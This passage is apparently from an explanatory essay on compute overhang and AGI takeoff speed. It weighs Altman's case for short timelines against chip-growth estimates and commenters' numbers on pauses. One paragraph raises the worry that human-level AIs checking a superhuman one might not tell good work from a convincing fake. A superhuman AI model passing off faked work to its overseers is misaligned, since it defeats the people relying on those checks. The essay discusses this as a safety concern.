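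Because AI's skills are uneven, the first human-level systems may already be superhuman in ways that matter, even while each one costs more than a person. One commenter expected that AI 10% better than people at conceptual thinking might already be 1,000% better at work that benefits from speed and running many copies in parallel. Greenblatt agreed that AI slightly better than people at everything could be far better at some things.

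Abundant human-level AI could also make the next step safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe, and notes that this is more likely to work if the generations are close in ability. In the example above, almost 10,000 human-level workers would be available to check each superhuman one. However, they might not be able to tell good work from a convincing fake, and a commenter on the post doubted that people could evaluate systems smarter than themselves at all.

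Genewein and colleagues suggest that the arrival of human-level AI may be better described as a series of changes than as one great change. If each new ability is scarce at first, falling costs may never let everyone catch up in some fields. For example, a company that defends its computers with last year's best AI, now cheap, could still lose to an attacker who can afford this year's.

### Whether building AI sooner leaves fewer spare chips

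If the danger comes from having too many chips when the software is ready, one response is to finish the software before there are so many. Altman made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest path was to reach AGI soon and have a slow takeoff. He argued that short timelines would make coordination easier, and that they would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt.

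*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest version of this case that its two writers could make, though neither was fully convinced by it. It argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then study very powerful systems and governments tend to regulate things that already exist. It could therefore make sense to give up some time before takeoff in exchange for more time during it.

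Commenters put rough numbers on this trade-off. One guessed that a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause while algorithms did not. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research. Together, these guesses imply that the pause would not be worth it, since it would gain six months of ordinary time and lose the equivalent of 30. But if takeoff time were only one and a half times as valuable, the pause would be worth it. A third commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology.

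Altman's argument has some force if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI companies do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, so a system that arrives two years earlier would have about a twelfth as much computation available.

But AI companies cause much of that growth. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* argues that Altman's plans to expand the supply of chips contradict his own reasoning about the overhang. In a later comment on the post, its author wrote that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025, and that the industry as a whole was investing enormous sums in data centres. A company that orders more chips so that it can build AI before chips accumulate may end up with a larger overhang than if it had waited.

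Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continue and human-level AI arrives in four years, computing capacity will have grown nearly 200-fold by then. Suppose instead that greater caution keeps investment flat and human-level AI takes eight years. Better hardware alone would raise capacity only 26-fold, so the slower path would end with about an eighth as much capacity. Investment probably wouldn't stay completely flat, but the example shows that a slower path doesn't necessarily end with more computing capacity.

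Altman's reasoning works better against a pause that begins after companies have built the chips, because the hardware would still be there when the pause ended. Even then, the number of AIs that can run depends on efficiency as well as the number of chips. If human-level AI arrives two years earlier, with a twelfth of the computation available, its first population is a twelfth as large. If efficiency then improves 20-fold a year, the same chips can make up the difference in ten months. If it improves fivefold a year, they need 18 months. Building AI sooner could therefore make the first systems scarcer and still create a deployment overhang a year or two later.
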